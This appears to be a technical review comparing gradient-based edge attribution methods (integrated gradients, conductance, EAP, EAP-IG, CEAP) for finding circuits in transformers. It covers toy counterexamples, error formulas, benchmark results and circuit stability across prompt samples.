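|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

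The second branch is linear. Its activation is y_2 = x, and it adds y_2/3 to the metric.

Patching the first branch lowers M by 2/3, and patching the second lowers it by 1. Conductance gives the same two numbers. Integrated gradients multiplies each branch's total change by its average gradient, which gives 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 for the first branch (y_1) and 3 × 1/3 = 1 for the second. It therefore ranks the first branch higher, although patching that branch has a smaller effect.

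The paper gives the two scores as 10/3 and 3, which are both three times too large. It changes the variable of integration from α to x = 3α but leaves out the required factor of 1/3. Because the error scales both scores equally, their order is still reversed and the conclusion stands.

Gradient-times-input does worse here. The gradient with respect to y_1 is 1 at both ends of the path, so the first branch scores 5/3 whichever end we use.

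The failure occurs because y_1 makes most of its move while M is flat. The covariance between y_1's gradient and its rate of change is 2/3 − 10/9 = −4/9, while the second branch's covariance is zero. When both scores are positive, they reverse the order of the patching effects if the weaker branch's covariance exceeds the stronger branch's by more than the effects differ. Here the covariances differ by 4/9 and the effects by only 1/3. The corners in the first branch, where its slope changes suddenly, don't cause the failure. Wu and colleagues note that rounding them off over a very short distance changes the score by an arbitrarily small amount.

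Something similar could happen in a transformer if an early head switches its attention while the component it feeds is saturated. The counterexample proves that integrated gradients can misrank separate branches, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a trained model.

### Where a transformer is additive

Wu and colleagues consider sums of branches relevant to transformers because the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs. But a sum of activations is different from a sum of functions of separate activations. If an MLP applies a non-linear function f to y_1 + y_2, the metric depends on f(y_1 + y_2), and the effect of patching y_1 depends on y_2, so the theorem doesn't apply to these two edges.

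When the metric is a difference in logits, the 157 edges into GPT-2 small's final output come closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. But their gradients are nearly constant with this metric, so all three scores are about equally accurate. The theorem gives a reason to prefer conductance only where the branches are both separate and curved.

The 156 edges into GPT-2 small's last MLP together form such a branch. The MLP's output goes only to the final output, so apart from the last layer normalisation, these edges act as one curved branch next to the edges that go directly to the final output. Their conductance scores add up to the effect of patching all 156 at once, which integrated gradients scores aren't guaranteed to do. But the edges share the MLP's neurons, so the theorem doesn't cover the effect of patching any one of them.

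### When branches interact

A small example shows how the scores can fail. Let

M = y_1y_2 + 0.1y_1

with y_1 = α and y_2 = α². The product resembles an attention head that multiplies a value, y_1, by an attention weight, y_2. The other term is a weak direct connection from y_1 to the output.

On the clean input M is 1.1. Setting y_1 to 0 removes both terms, so its patching effect is 1.1. Setting y_2 to 0 leaves 0.1, so its effect is 1.0. The scores are:

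| Quantity | y_1 | y_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 1.100 | 1.000 | 2.100 |
| Gradient-times-input, clean end | 1.100 | 1.000 | 2.100 |
| Integrated gradients (input path) | 0.433 | 0.500 | 0.933 |
| Conductance | 0.433 | 0.667 | 1.100 |
| Integrated gradients (activation space) | 0.600 | 0.500 | 1.100 |

Integrated gradients along the input path and conductance both wrongly rank y_2 first. Conductance exaggerates the difference, even though the theorem is about conductance. The simplest method, gradient-times-input at the clean end, predicts the effect of patching exactly, because M is linear in each activation when the other stays fixed.

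The conductance ranking also depends on how quickly the activations move between the two prompts, while the patching effects depend only on the endpoints. If y_2 is the square root of α instead of its square, conductance becomes 0.767 for y_1 and 0.333 for y_2. The order is now correct, although the endpoints and the metric are the same as before.

Gradient-times-input isn't a safe alternative. For M = y_1²y_2 + 0.1y_2, with both activations equal to α, patching y_1 changes M by 1.0 and patching y_2 changes it by 1.1. Gradient-times-input at the clean end gives scores of 2.0 and 1.1, while conductance and both versions of integrated gradients give 0.667 and 0.433. All four methods put the two edges in the wrong order.

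#### The gap between conductance and patching

The difference between an edge's conductance and its patching effect has an exact formula. Let a be the edge's activation and u be all the other activations in a cut that contains the edge. The gradient on the edge, g(a, u), depends on both.

Patching moves a while u keeps its clean value, u(1). With u fixed, M depends only on a, so integrating the gradient along any path from a(0) to a(1) gives the patching effect. In particular, we can use the path that a follows when the embeddings move:

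P = ∫ g(a(α), u(1)) · (da/dα) dα

Conductance uses the same path for a, but u is now a blend of clean and corrupted values as well:

Cond = ∫ g(a(α), u(α)) · (da/dα) dα

Subtracting gives

P − Cond = ∫ [g(a(α), u(1)) − g(a(α), u(α))] · (da/dα) dα

The bracketed term is how much partially corrupting the other edges changes this edge's gradient. It is zero when the branches are separate. In the attention-weight example, it subtracts 0.667 from the score of y_1 and 0.333 from the score of y_2, which is enough to reverse them.

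Wu and colleagues acknowledge this kind of mismatch in an appendix. Once a researcher patches the edges outside a circuit, the activations no longer follow the path used to compute the scores, which causes errors that Wu and colleagues describe as "difficult to control or even quantify". The formula above does quantify the error for one edge, but evaluating it takes many more runs than patching the edge.

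#### Redundant edges

The mismatch is not always a disadvantage. Suppose M = min(y_1 + y_2, 1) and both activations rise from 0 to 1 together. Patching either one alone has no effect, as with the two redundant heads described earlier, and gradient-times-input at the clean end correctly predicts this.

Conductance and integrated gradients both give each edge a score of ½, which wrongly predicts the effect of patching either edge alone. But patching both edges together lowers M by 1, so a researcher who wants to build a circuit may still prefer these scores.

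#### Activations that double back

Conductance can also give a large score to an activation that ends where it began. An earlier example multiplied an activation that rises and returns by one that rises steadily:

M = y_1y_2, with y_1 = 4α(1 − α) and y_2 = α

Conductance gives y_1 a score of −⅔, although its patching effect and integrated-gradients score are both 0. The gradient with respect to y_1 is y_2, which is small in the first half of the path, when y_1 rises, and large in the second half, when y_1 falls. The rise therefore adds ⅙ to the conductance score and the fall subtracts ⅚.

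y_1 gets a negative score, although raising it never lowers M as long as y_2 is positive. Lundstrom and colleagues identified this problem in paths that double back. Ranking by absolute value doesn't help, because y_1 then ties with y_2, which scores ⅔.

In a sum of separate branches, the gradient with respect to an activation depends only on that activation's own value, so if the activation changes and then returns to an earlier value, the contributions from the two changes cancel exactly. The cancellation fails when another activation changes the gradient between them.

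The score of −⅔ reflects the effect of y_1 along the path, where M rises to about 0.59 and y_1 then brings it back to 0. But M rises and falls this way only on blended embeddings, whereas patching uses activations from two real prompts.

### The argument from first-order approximation

Wu and colleagues anticipate the objection that few real functions are sums of separate branches. They call additive order preservation a "minimal desideratum" and add that the first-order Taylor expansion of any function is such a sum, so studying these sums should give some insight into more complicated functions.

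The first half of this reply is reasonable. A score that misranks separate branches has a known defect, whatever happens elsewhere. The second half gives no reason to choose conductance, though. Around the clean input, the first-order expansion is

M ≈ M(x1) + Σ_b g_b(1) · (y_b − y_b(1))

Every branch in this sum is linear, so all gradients are constant, and gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and conductance all equal the patching effect. The counterexample to integrated gradients requires a curved branch, which a first-order expansion does not have.

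The scores begin to differ at second order, where interactions between edges also appear. Suppose M is a quadratic function of the activations in a cut. To keep the algebra short, let each activation be a single number that changes at a constant rate, and let δ_b be activation b's clean value minus its corrupted value. The second derivative of M with respect to activation b, H_bb, measures the edge's own curvature. The mixed second derivative, H_bc, measures how much a change in activation c alters the gradient on edge b.

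From the earlier Taylor expansion, the patching effect is

P_b = g_b(1)δ_b − ½H_bbδ_b²

and gradient-times-input at the clean end keeps only the first term.

For conductance, the gradient changes at a steady rate along the path, so its average lies halfway between its two endpoint values:

Cond_b = δ_b × [g_b(1) − ½ Σ_c H_bcδ_c]

The sum includes edge b itself. That term supplies exactly the curvature correction that gradient-times-input lacks, and the rest are errors:

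Cond_b − P_b = −½ Σ_(c≠b) H_bcδ_bδ_c

Conductance therefore removes the error caused by the edge's own curvature but adds half of each interaction between that edge and the others in the cut. Integrated gradients has the same error here because the activations change at a constant rate. If the rate varies, the covariance adds a further difference.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the model. An edge in the middle of GPT-2 small shares a cut with thousands of others. Its interactions with them may partly cancel, or they may add up to far more than the edge's own curvature.

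Halving δ_b cuts the gradient-times-input error to a quarter, as before, but only halves the conductance error, which therefore stays the same fraction of the effect. If an edge changes very little while the rest of the model changes a lot, the relative error of gradient-times-input at the clean end approaches zero, but that of conductance and integrated gradients may not.

### Is completeness worth having?

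The interaction examples make it unclear whether scores should add up to the total change in the metric. Apollo Research treats this property, called completeness, as a basic requirement of attribution. Its post accompanies work on finding weakly connected parts of a network, including *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024).

In the comments, one reader says attribution doesn't need completeness. The reader thinks no sensible method can deliver it, and holds the same view of attribution in other fields, such as decision making. The reader also sees no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. Someone defending the post asks whether the reader would also reject Shapley values, the standard way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The defender argues that completeness keeps scores properly normalised, and that unbounded numbers hardly count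 as attributions. Both say they aren't very confident.

The objection to baseline gradients also applies to conductance. In the attention-weight example, y_1 loses most of its score because the gradients near the corrupted end are small, but patching y_1 in the clean run never involves a corrupted y_2.

With only two edges, it is easy to see what the disagreement is about. Define their interaction as

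I = M(both clean) − M(only y_1 clean) − M(only y_2 clean) + M(both corrupted)

The two patching effects add up to I plus the total change in M. In the attention-weight example, I = 1.1 − 0.1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the effects add up to 2.1, although M changes by 1.1. For the two redundant edges, I is −1, so the effects add up to 0, although M changes by 1.

Any complete score has to remove I from the patching effects. In the attention-weight example, conductance takes ⅔ of it from y_1 and ⅓ from y_2. The straight path through activation space takes half from each, and with two edges Shapley values always do the same. Patching one edge at a time can't show which split is right, because it measures the effects before any of I is removed.

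Completeness doesn't help predict the effect of patching an edge, and enforcing it can make the prediction worse. But dividing the observed change in behaviour among the edges requires completeness by definition, as well as a rule for dividing interactions.

Completeness matters in practice for circuit discovery, even though circuit discovery uses only the ranking of the edges. The greedy procedure compares edges from different depths, and completeness makes the scores across every cut add up to the same total. In the earlier chain with a = x² and M = a², patching either link lowers M by 1, and conductance gives both links a score of 1. Integrated gradients gives 1 to the link from the input but only ⅔ to the deeper one, so the deeper link could lose its place in the circuit to an edge that has a smaller effect.

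Scores that are complete for each prompt may no longer be complete once they are combined across a dataset. Apollo Research combines the scores from different inputs by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. It acknowledges that the result is no longer complete but reports that the method works in practice. CEAP and EAP-IG use a signed average, which preserves completeness but lets positive and negative scores cancel. Squaring the scores prevents this cancellation.

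### Measured agreement with ablation and patching

The oldest measurements come from image and text classifiers, where researchers used ablation, which switches a unit off or resets it to a baseline value. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier, using 100 images. For each image, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance (a filter is a group of units that look for the same pattern in different places) and switched them off one at a time. They recorded how far the score of the predicted label fell, then repeated the process for three other measures. They did the same kind of test on the sentiment classifier described earlier, with 100 sentences. The correlations with the effect of ablation were:

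| Measure | Image classifier | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence (average gradient alone) | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient times activation came first on both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues caution that the test favours it artificially, because switching off one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient in one large step.

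Whether that counts as an artefact depends on the purpose of the score. If the score is meant to predict the effect of disabling one unit, a method that resembles the test is a good predictor. But the test also favours gradient times activation for a reason unrelated to interactions. Switching off a filter sets its output to zero, and gradient times activation estimates the effect of that change. Conductance measures the effect of a change from the filter's activation on a baseline image, which need not be zero. This difference in baselines may explain part of the gap.

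Conductance did better in another test in the same paper. Dhamdhere and colleagues used each measure to choose a few filters per label, then trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. With the smallest selection, accuracy over four sets of labels was 69% for filters chosen by conductance and 57% for those chosen by gradient times activation. With the largest selection, the accuracies were 88% and 84%. So the measure that best predicted single ablations was not the best at finding filters that characterise a class.

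Shrikumar and colleagues removed the mismatch in baselines. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they reset units to their activations on an all-black image, the same baseline they used for the scores. They also reset many units together, choosing the 10% of units in each layer whose activations differed most from the baseline. They then compared the sum of these units' scores with the actual change in output.

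In the first layer, conductance had a mean absolute error of 457.9, and the gradient times the change in activation had an error of 457.3. In the second layer, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 made conductance very slightly less accurate in both layers, so its errors didn't come from a coarse approximation of the integral.

Shrikumar and colleagues also tested DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the baseline back through the network instead of gradients. Its default version reduced the errors to 422.2 and 145.7. DeepLIFT and conductance both satisfy completeness, but their errors differed by more than 100 in the second layer. Gradient-times-input does not satisfy completeness, yet it tied with conductance, so the property gave conductance no advantage in this test. They warn against generalising from this tie because they expect the two methods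 to differ where units saturate.

Neither experiment involves a transformer or its edges. Hanna and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small on six tasks and compared the effects with the EAP and EAP-IG scores. The correlation between EAP-IG and the patching effects was above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's was always lower.

EAP-IG had no consistent advantage over EAP on other measures of agreement. Its average error was smaller than EAP's on most tasks, but the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. When Hanna and colleagues ranked all the edges by absolute value, EAP's ranking matched the patching ranking significantly better than EAP-IG's did.

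These results are compatible because the two statistics emphasise different edges. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation depends heavily on the few edges with very large effects. The comparison of rankings used Kendall correlation, which measures how often both rankings put a pair of edges in the same order, across all pairs. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and only 2.4% of them include any of the top 400, so the statistic mostly reflects the order of edges with little effect.

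To focus on the important edges, Hanna and colleagues counted how many of each score's top n edges were also in the top n by patching, for n up to 400. EAP-IG generally shared more edges with patching than EAP did only when n was below about 50. On subject–verb agreement, patching and EAP-IG both gave a high score to an especially important edge, the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, but EAP did not.

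The second-order formulas may explain this pattern, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. The most important edges often carry large changes, so curvature and saturation can badly distort an estimate based on a single gradient, and averaging over the path helps. Most edges carry small changes, for which the clean-end gradient is nearly exact, while a path average includes gradients from runs in which everything else is partly corrupted.

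For example, suppose a head's attention weight rises symmetrically from 0.01 to 0.99 along the path, and one edge changes the value copied by the head by 0.01. Let M be the head's output. Patching this edge changes M by 0.0099, which is also its EAP score. The weight averages 0.5 over the path, so the edge's EAP-IG score is only 0.005.

Hanna and colleagues did not include conductance in this comparison. Conductance would give the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP the same score as EAP-IG, because the embeddings change at a constant rate. It would also give the small edge in the example a score of 0.005 if that edge's activation changes at a constant rate.

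## Which score finds more faithful or more stable circuits?

EAP-IG's circuits are usually at least as faithful as EAP's, and on some tasks far more faithful. CEAP scores edges by conductance. CEAP's circuits vary less across samples of prompts than EAP-IG's but are not consistently more faithful.

### EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges for six tasks, and up to 2,000 where no smaller circuit was faithful. They wanted circuits that kept at least 85% of the behaviour with 1–2% of the model's edges. For comparison, they built circuits from exact patching effects.

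EAP-IG's advantage was largest on subject–verb agreement and hypernymy, where the model completes a phrase such as "diamonds, and other" with a category. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. One reason was that EAP gave a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. EAP also selected many heads with no inputs in the circuit, which the pruning step then deleted. At targets of 100 and 200 edges, pruning removed the entire circuit.

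On the hypernymy task, a 2,000-edge circuit from EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful, while EAP's was about half as faithful. No circuit built from exact patching effects matched the EAP-IG circuit. Hanna and colleagues caution that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well partly because it left out heads that lower the metric.

The other tasks showed smaller differences. EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size when the model had to name a capital city's country, and about 0.1 higher in small circuits when it had to choose a later year. On gendered pronouns, both methods exceeded 0.8 but trailed exact patching in circuits of up to 500 edges. On indirect object identification, both levelled off at about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8. That gap appeared with the logit difference but not with KL divergence.

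Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task. EAP-IG again did better wherever the two methods clearly differed, but EAP no longer failed completely on subject–verb agreement.

### Results from the MIB benchmark

The MIB benchmark extended the comparison to larger models and harder tasks, using two measures. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. A CPR above 1 means the circuits, on average, show the behaviour more strongly than the whole model. Mueller and colleagues choose edges by absolute score for CMD and by signed score for CPR.

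| Task | Model | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| Indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 3.20 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
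| Simple multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| Simple multiple choice | Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
| Simple multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Science questions, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| Science questions, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Science questions, hard | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

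EAP-IG is clearly better than EAP at finding edges that support the behaviour. It has the higher CPR in all eleven rows. On Qwen's indirect-object task, EAP's CPR is 0.26, no better than the 0.28 for randomly scored edges.

The CMD results are much closer. EAP-IG does better in four rows, EAP does better in three, and they tie in four. EAP-IG has the better average (0.068 against 0.075), but only because of Qwen's indirect-object task. Over the other ten rows, EAP averages 0.068 and EAP-IG averages 0.073.

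CMD also depends little on the small circuits that Hanna and colleagues were looking for. The trapezoidal rule weights each circuit by the range of sizes around it, so the circuit with half the model's edges gets 40% of the weight. The five smallest circuits, with 0.1% to 2% of the edges, get 3.4% between them. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness at those five sizes and perfect faithfulness above them would have a CMD of 0.03, which is what EAP and EAP-IG both scored on GPT-2 small. The benchmark result is therefore compatible with the much lower faithfulness of small circuits on the same task.

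Exact patching did best on the indirect-object task with GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30. But on Qwen its CMD was 0.49 for indirect objects and 0.36 for multiple choice, far worse than either gradient method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow, and mention that testing one edge at a time misses interactions between edges.

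The benchmark also includes a small model trained to perform indirect object identification with a known circuit. On this model, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit. EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG 0.71, the activation-space version of EAP-IG 0.81, and exact patching only 0.28.

#### Combining scores and changing the selection

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit track. The results include no conductance scores because the competition took place before CEAP appeared.

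Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning, which trains a mask over the edges. Averaging raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43 on GPT-2 small, and from 1.63 to 1.88 on Qwen's indirect-object task. CMD did not change in either case, but it fell from 0.08 to 0.04 on Qwen's multiple-choice task. The methods seem to make partly different errors, which averaging reduces.

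*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scored whole paths from the embeddings to the output. On indirect object identification, the CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.57 for Qwen, perhaps because the search found too few of the larger model's paths.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they chose edges. One change tests whether stable scores make better circuits. They scored every edge on ten resamples of the data and kept an edge only if the confidence interval for its score lay clearly on one side of zero. On the validation data, this filter raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task but made CMD worse in four. On Qwen's indirect-object task, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

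One possible reason is that an edge with inconsistent effects still contributes to the model's behavior. Removing it may leave a circuit that performs the task well but no longer behaves like the model.

### Why circuits change when the data change

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. A researcher wants to know which edges matter for a task in general but finds the circuit from only a sample of prompts, so a different sample may give a different circuit.

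They tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them tuned to follow instructions. For each task, they bootstrapped 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement. They found a circuit for each dataset and compared every pair of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined.

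The average index was 0.561. For two circuits of 1,000 edges each, that would mean about 719 shared edges. The results varied widely:

| Model | Task | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Indirect object | 0.39 | 0.66 |
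| Llama-3.2-1B | Later year | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Indirect object | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Later year | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The subject–verb circuits for the two Llama models are among the more stable in the table, yet their circuit error is at least 75%. The circuits for choosing a later year are much less stable, but their error is only about 20%.

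#### From variable scores to different circuits

Edge scores vary across prompts partly because the edges' actual effects in the model vary. Méloux and colleagues measured exact patching effects on individual prompts in GPT-2 small and found that, for a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. EAP's scores varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean, so the gradient estimate adds further variation.

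Averaging over prompts reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, the average over n independent prompts has a standard error of 1/√n times the mean, which is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. An edge whose score is far above the cutoff will be in almost every circuit, but one within a few per cent of the cutoff may be in one circuit and not the next.

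Greedy selection can then turn one small difference into several. If the edge that would connect a component to the circuit just misses the cutoff, the component's incoming edges are excluded too, and the circuit may lose a whole branch.

Small circuits can also make the index look worse. On indirect object identification, the circuits found in the instruction-tuned Llama model had only 3 to 12 edges, depending on the settings. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 5/7, or 0.71. That is below the threshold that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest, which calls a circuit stable if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

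The bootstrap figures may also reflect more than sampling noise. A resample of n prompts should change an average about as much as a fresh dataset of n prompts would, but the average index was 0.561 with resamples and 0.790 with fresh datasets from the same generator. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, the circuit error also fell from 0.66 with resamples to 0.15 with fresh datasets. A drop this large suggests that the two conditions differed in some other way, such as dataset size or content.

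The choice of method also affected which edges the circuits contained. On the later-year task, Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each circuit with the most typical one. Six had errors of 0.19 or 0.20, but their overlap with the typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. Circuits that share few edges can therefore match the model's answers about equally often, so faithfulness alone is not enough to identify the right one.

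### CEAP against EAP-IG

Wu and colleagues tested whether conductance reduces the variation between samples. They used GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on three tasks: subject–verb agreement, indirect object identification and choosing a later year. The procedure was:

1. Generate about 10,000 pairs of prompts for a task.
2. Draw four subsets of 1,000 pairs, without replacement.
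3. Score every edge on each subset with EAP-IG and CEAP, using 200 steps for both.
4. Build circuits of many sizes with the greedy procedure.
5. At each size, compare the four circuits from each method in pairs, which gives six Jaccard indices per method.

They analysed each prompt template separately. A template is a sentence frame with slots for words, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]". The metric was the logit difference for the indirect-object task and the probability difference for the other two tasks.

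CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. The paper plots this comparison as curves and gives no overall averages, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

A method could get a perfect index by choosing the same irrelevant edges every time, so Wu and colleagues also checked unfaithfulness. CEAP's circuits reached low unfaithfulness across the tasks. On GPT-2 XL, they did so with fewer edges than EAP-IG's for nearly all the subject–verb templates, but neither method was clearly better on the other two tasks. Across the whole experiment, CEAP had no consistent advantage in faithfulness.

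#### Why the circuits were not more faithful

Wu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch described earlier, in which patching the edges outside the circuit takes the model off the path that both methods use to score edges. They think the resulting errors can hide any benefit from better scores.

An example with three simple functions shows how serious the problem can be. Suppose y₁ and y₂ both rise from 0 to 1 at a constant rate, and the circuit keeps only y₁.

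| Metric | Conductance of each | EAP-IG score of each | Faithfulness with only y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁y₂ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| (y₁ + y₂)/2 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| min(y₁ + y₂, 1) | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The scores are the same in every row, but the circuit keeps none, half or all of the behaviour. In the first row both activations are necessary, and in the last either one is enough. No rule that selects edges from these scores alone could distinguish the three cases.

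How researchers average faithfulness can also change a comparison. Suppose the full model's metric changes by 1 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and a circuit falls short by 0.02 on both. Dividing each shortfall by that prompt's change gives unfaithfulness values of 0.02 and 2, which average 1.01. Dividing the total shortfall by the total change instead gives about 0.04. Wu and colleagues recommend the second calculation because it stops prompts with tiny changes from dominating the result. Its drawback is that a shortfall on one prompt can cancel an excess on another.

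### How strong is the evidence for stability?

The six Jaccard indices are not independent, because each circuit appears in three of them and a single unusual circuit lowers all three. Their standard deviation therefore doesn't measure how much the average would change if the researchers drew four new subsets. Results at neighbouring circuit sizes are not independent either, since they use the same edge scores. The agreement across four models and three tasks is better evidence than the error bars in any one plot.

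Each circuit may also be built from less data than it appears. Wu and colleagues report subset sizes for a whole task but build circuits for each template. Subject–verb agreement has 30 templates, so if a subset of 1,000 prompt pairs covers them equally, each circuit is built from only about 33 pairs. Some of the instability could then come from small samples, and the difference between the methods might shrink with more data.

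#### What stability within a template means

Prompts from one template differ only in the words that fill its slots. A circuit therefore counts as stable in this experiment if it stays the same when the nouns and verbs change within one kind of sentence, which is a narrower standard than stability across a task.

Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find circuits for individual subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

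In one case, researchers tested the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the prompt "The teachers the parent". The full model's metric on the second prompt was 0.12, and that prompt's own circuit gave 0.07. The first prompt's circuit gave −0.22, meaning it favoured the wrong verb form. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.126. A circuit could fail badly on the second template even if it never changed when researchers resampled the first.

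High overlap doesn't guarantee faithfulness within a task either. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the indirect-object circuit earlier researchers had found by hand. Its faithfulness was zero, while the corresponding circuit for choosing a later year reached 51%. A circuit can include nearly all the right components and still be unfaithful because it lacks a few important connections.

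#### Why conductance might be more stable

Wu and colleagues think CEAP is more stable because it identifies important edges in a more principled way, and they cite their theorem on additive order preservation. But the theorem is about ranking branches correctly on a given prompt. Stability is about how much the ranking changes between samples, so a score that makes the same mistake on every prompt can still be stable.

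Their description of EAP-IG as a noisy version of CEAP offers a more direct explanation, but it needs a condition. Call the difference between an edge's conductance and its EAP-IG score the gap. Across prompts,

Var(EAP-IG) = Var(conductance) + Var(gap) − 2 Cov(conductance, gap)

If the gap is uncorrelated with conductance, the last term is zero and EAP-IG varies more than conductance. But suppose conductance is 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, while the gap is 0 and 2. EAP-IG is then 1 on both prompts, so it varies less than conductance.

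CEAP's circuits overlap more, which suggests that the first pattern is more common among the edges near the cutoff. But overlap also depends on how far apart the edges' average scores are. Two methods with equally noisy scores can differ in stability if one leaves a wider gap between the scores of the edges it keeps and those it drops. Comparing the variance of individual edge scores would distinguish between these explanations.

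#### Does the advantage survive with fewer steps?

The experiment used 200 steps, while EAP-IG normally uses five. That many steps makes it a fair test of the two integrals, but researchers can't use the result to choose between the methods at five steps, where numerical error matters more.

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, 200 steps take about 38 times as much compute per pair of prompts as five-step EAP-IG. A researcher could instead use that compute to run five-step EAP-IG on about 38 times as many prompts, if that many were available. This would reduce the standard error of each average score by a factor of about six. For someone who mainly wants stable circuits, using more prompts may work better than changing the score. A comparison at equal compute would show whether it does.

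Wu and colleagues have released an implementation of CEAP built on the TransformerLens library, which would make such a test fairly easy. Researchers could also submit CEAP to the MIB leaderboard, which accepts new edge scores, and compare it with the methods in the shared task on the same private test data.

### Changing the path or the backward pass

CEAP keeps EAP-IG's path and gradients and changes only the weights. Other methods change the path or the gradients themselves.

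EAP-GP, from Zhang, Dong and colleagues, replaces the straight line between the two inputs with a path that adapts to the gradients. At each step, it follows the difference between the gradients on the corrupted and clean inputs, to try to avoid flat regions. They tested it on six datasets with GPT-2 small, medium and XL, and reported that it improved faithfulness by up to 17.7% over earlier methods. Conductance can also be used with this kind of path, because it can weight gradients by the actual activation changes along a curved path as well as a straight one.

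RelP, from Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output backwards under rules designed to reduce noise and preserve the total. It does not integrate along a path, and it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as EAP. On indirect object identification, its scores for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching.

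That result is for whole components, but Arora and colleagues reported in January 2026 that RelP also beat integrated gradients on edges. If this holds across more tasks, the choice of backward pass may matter more for faithfulness than how a method weights the gradients along a path.
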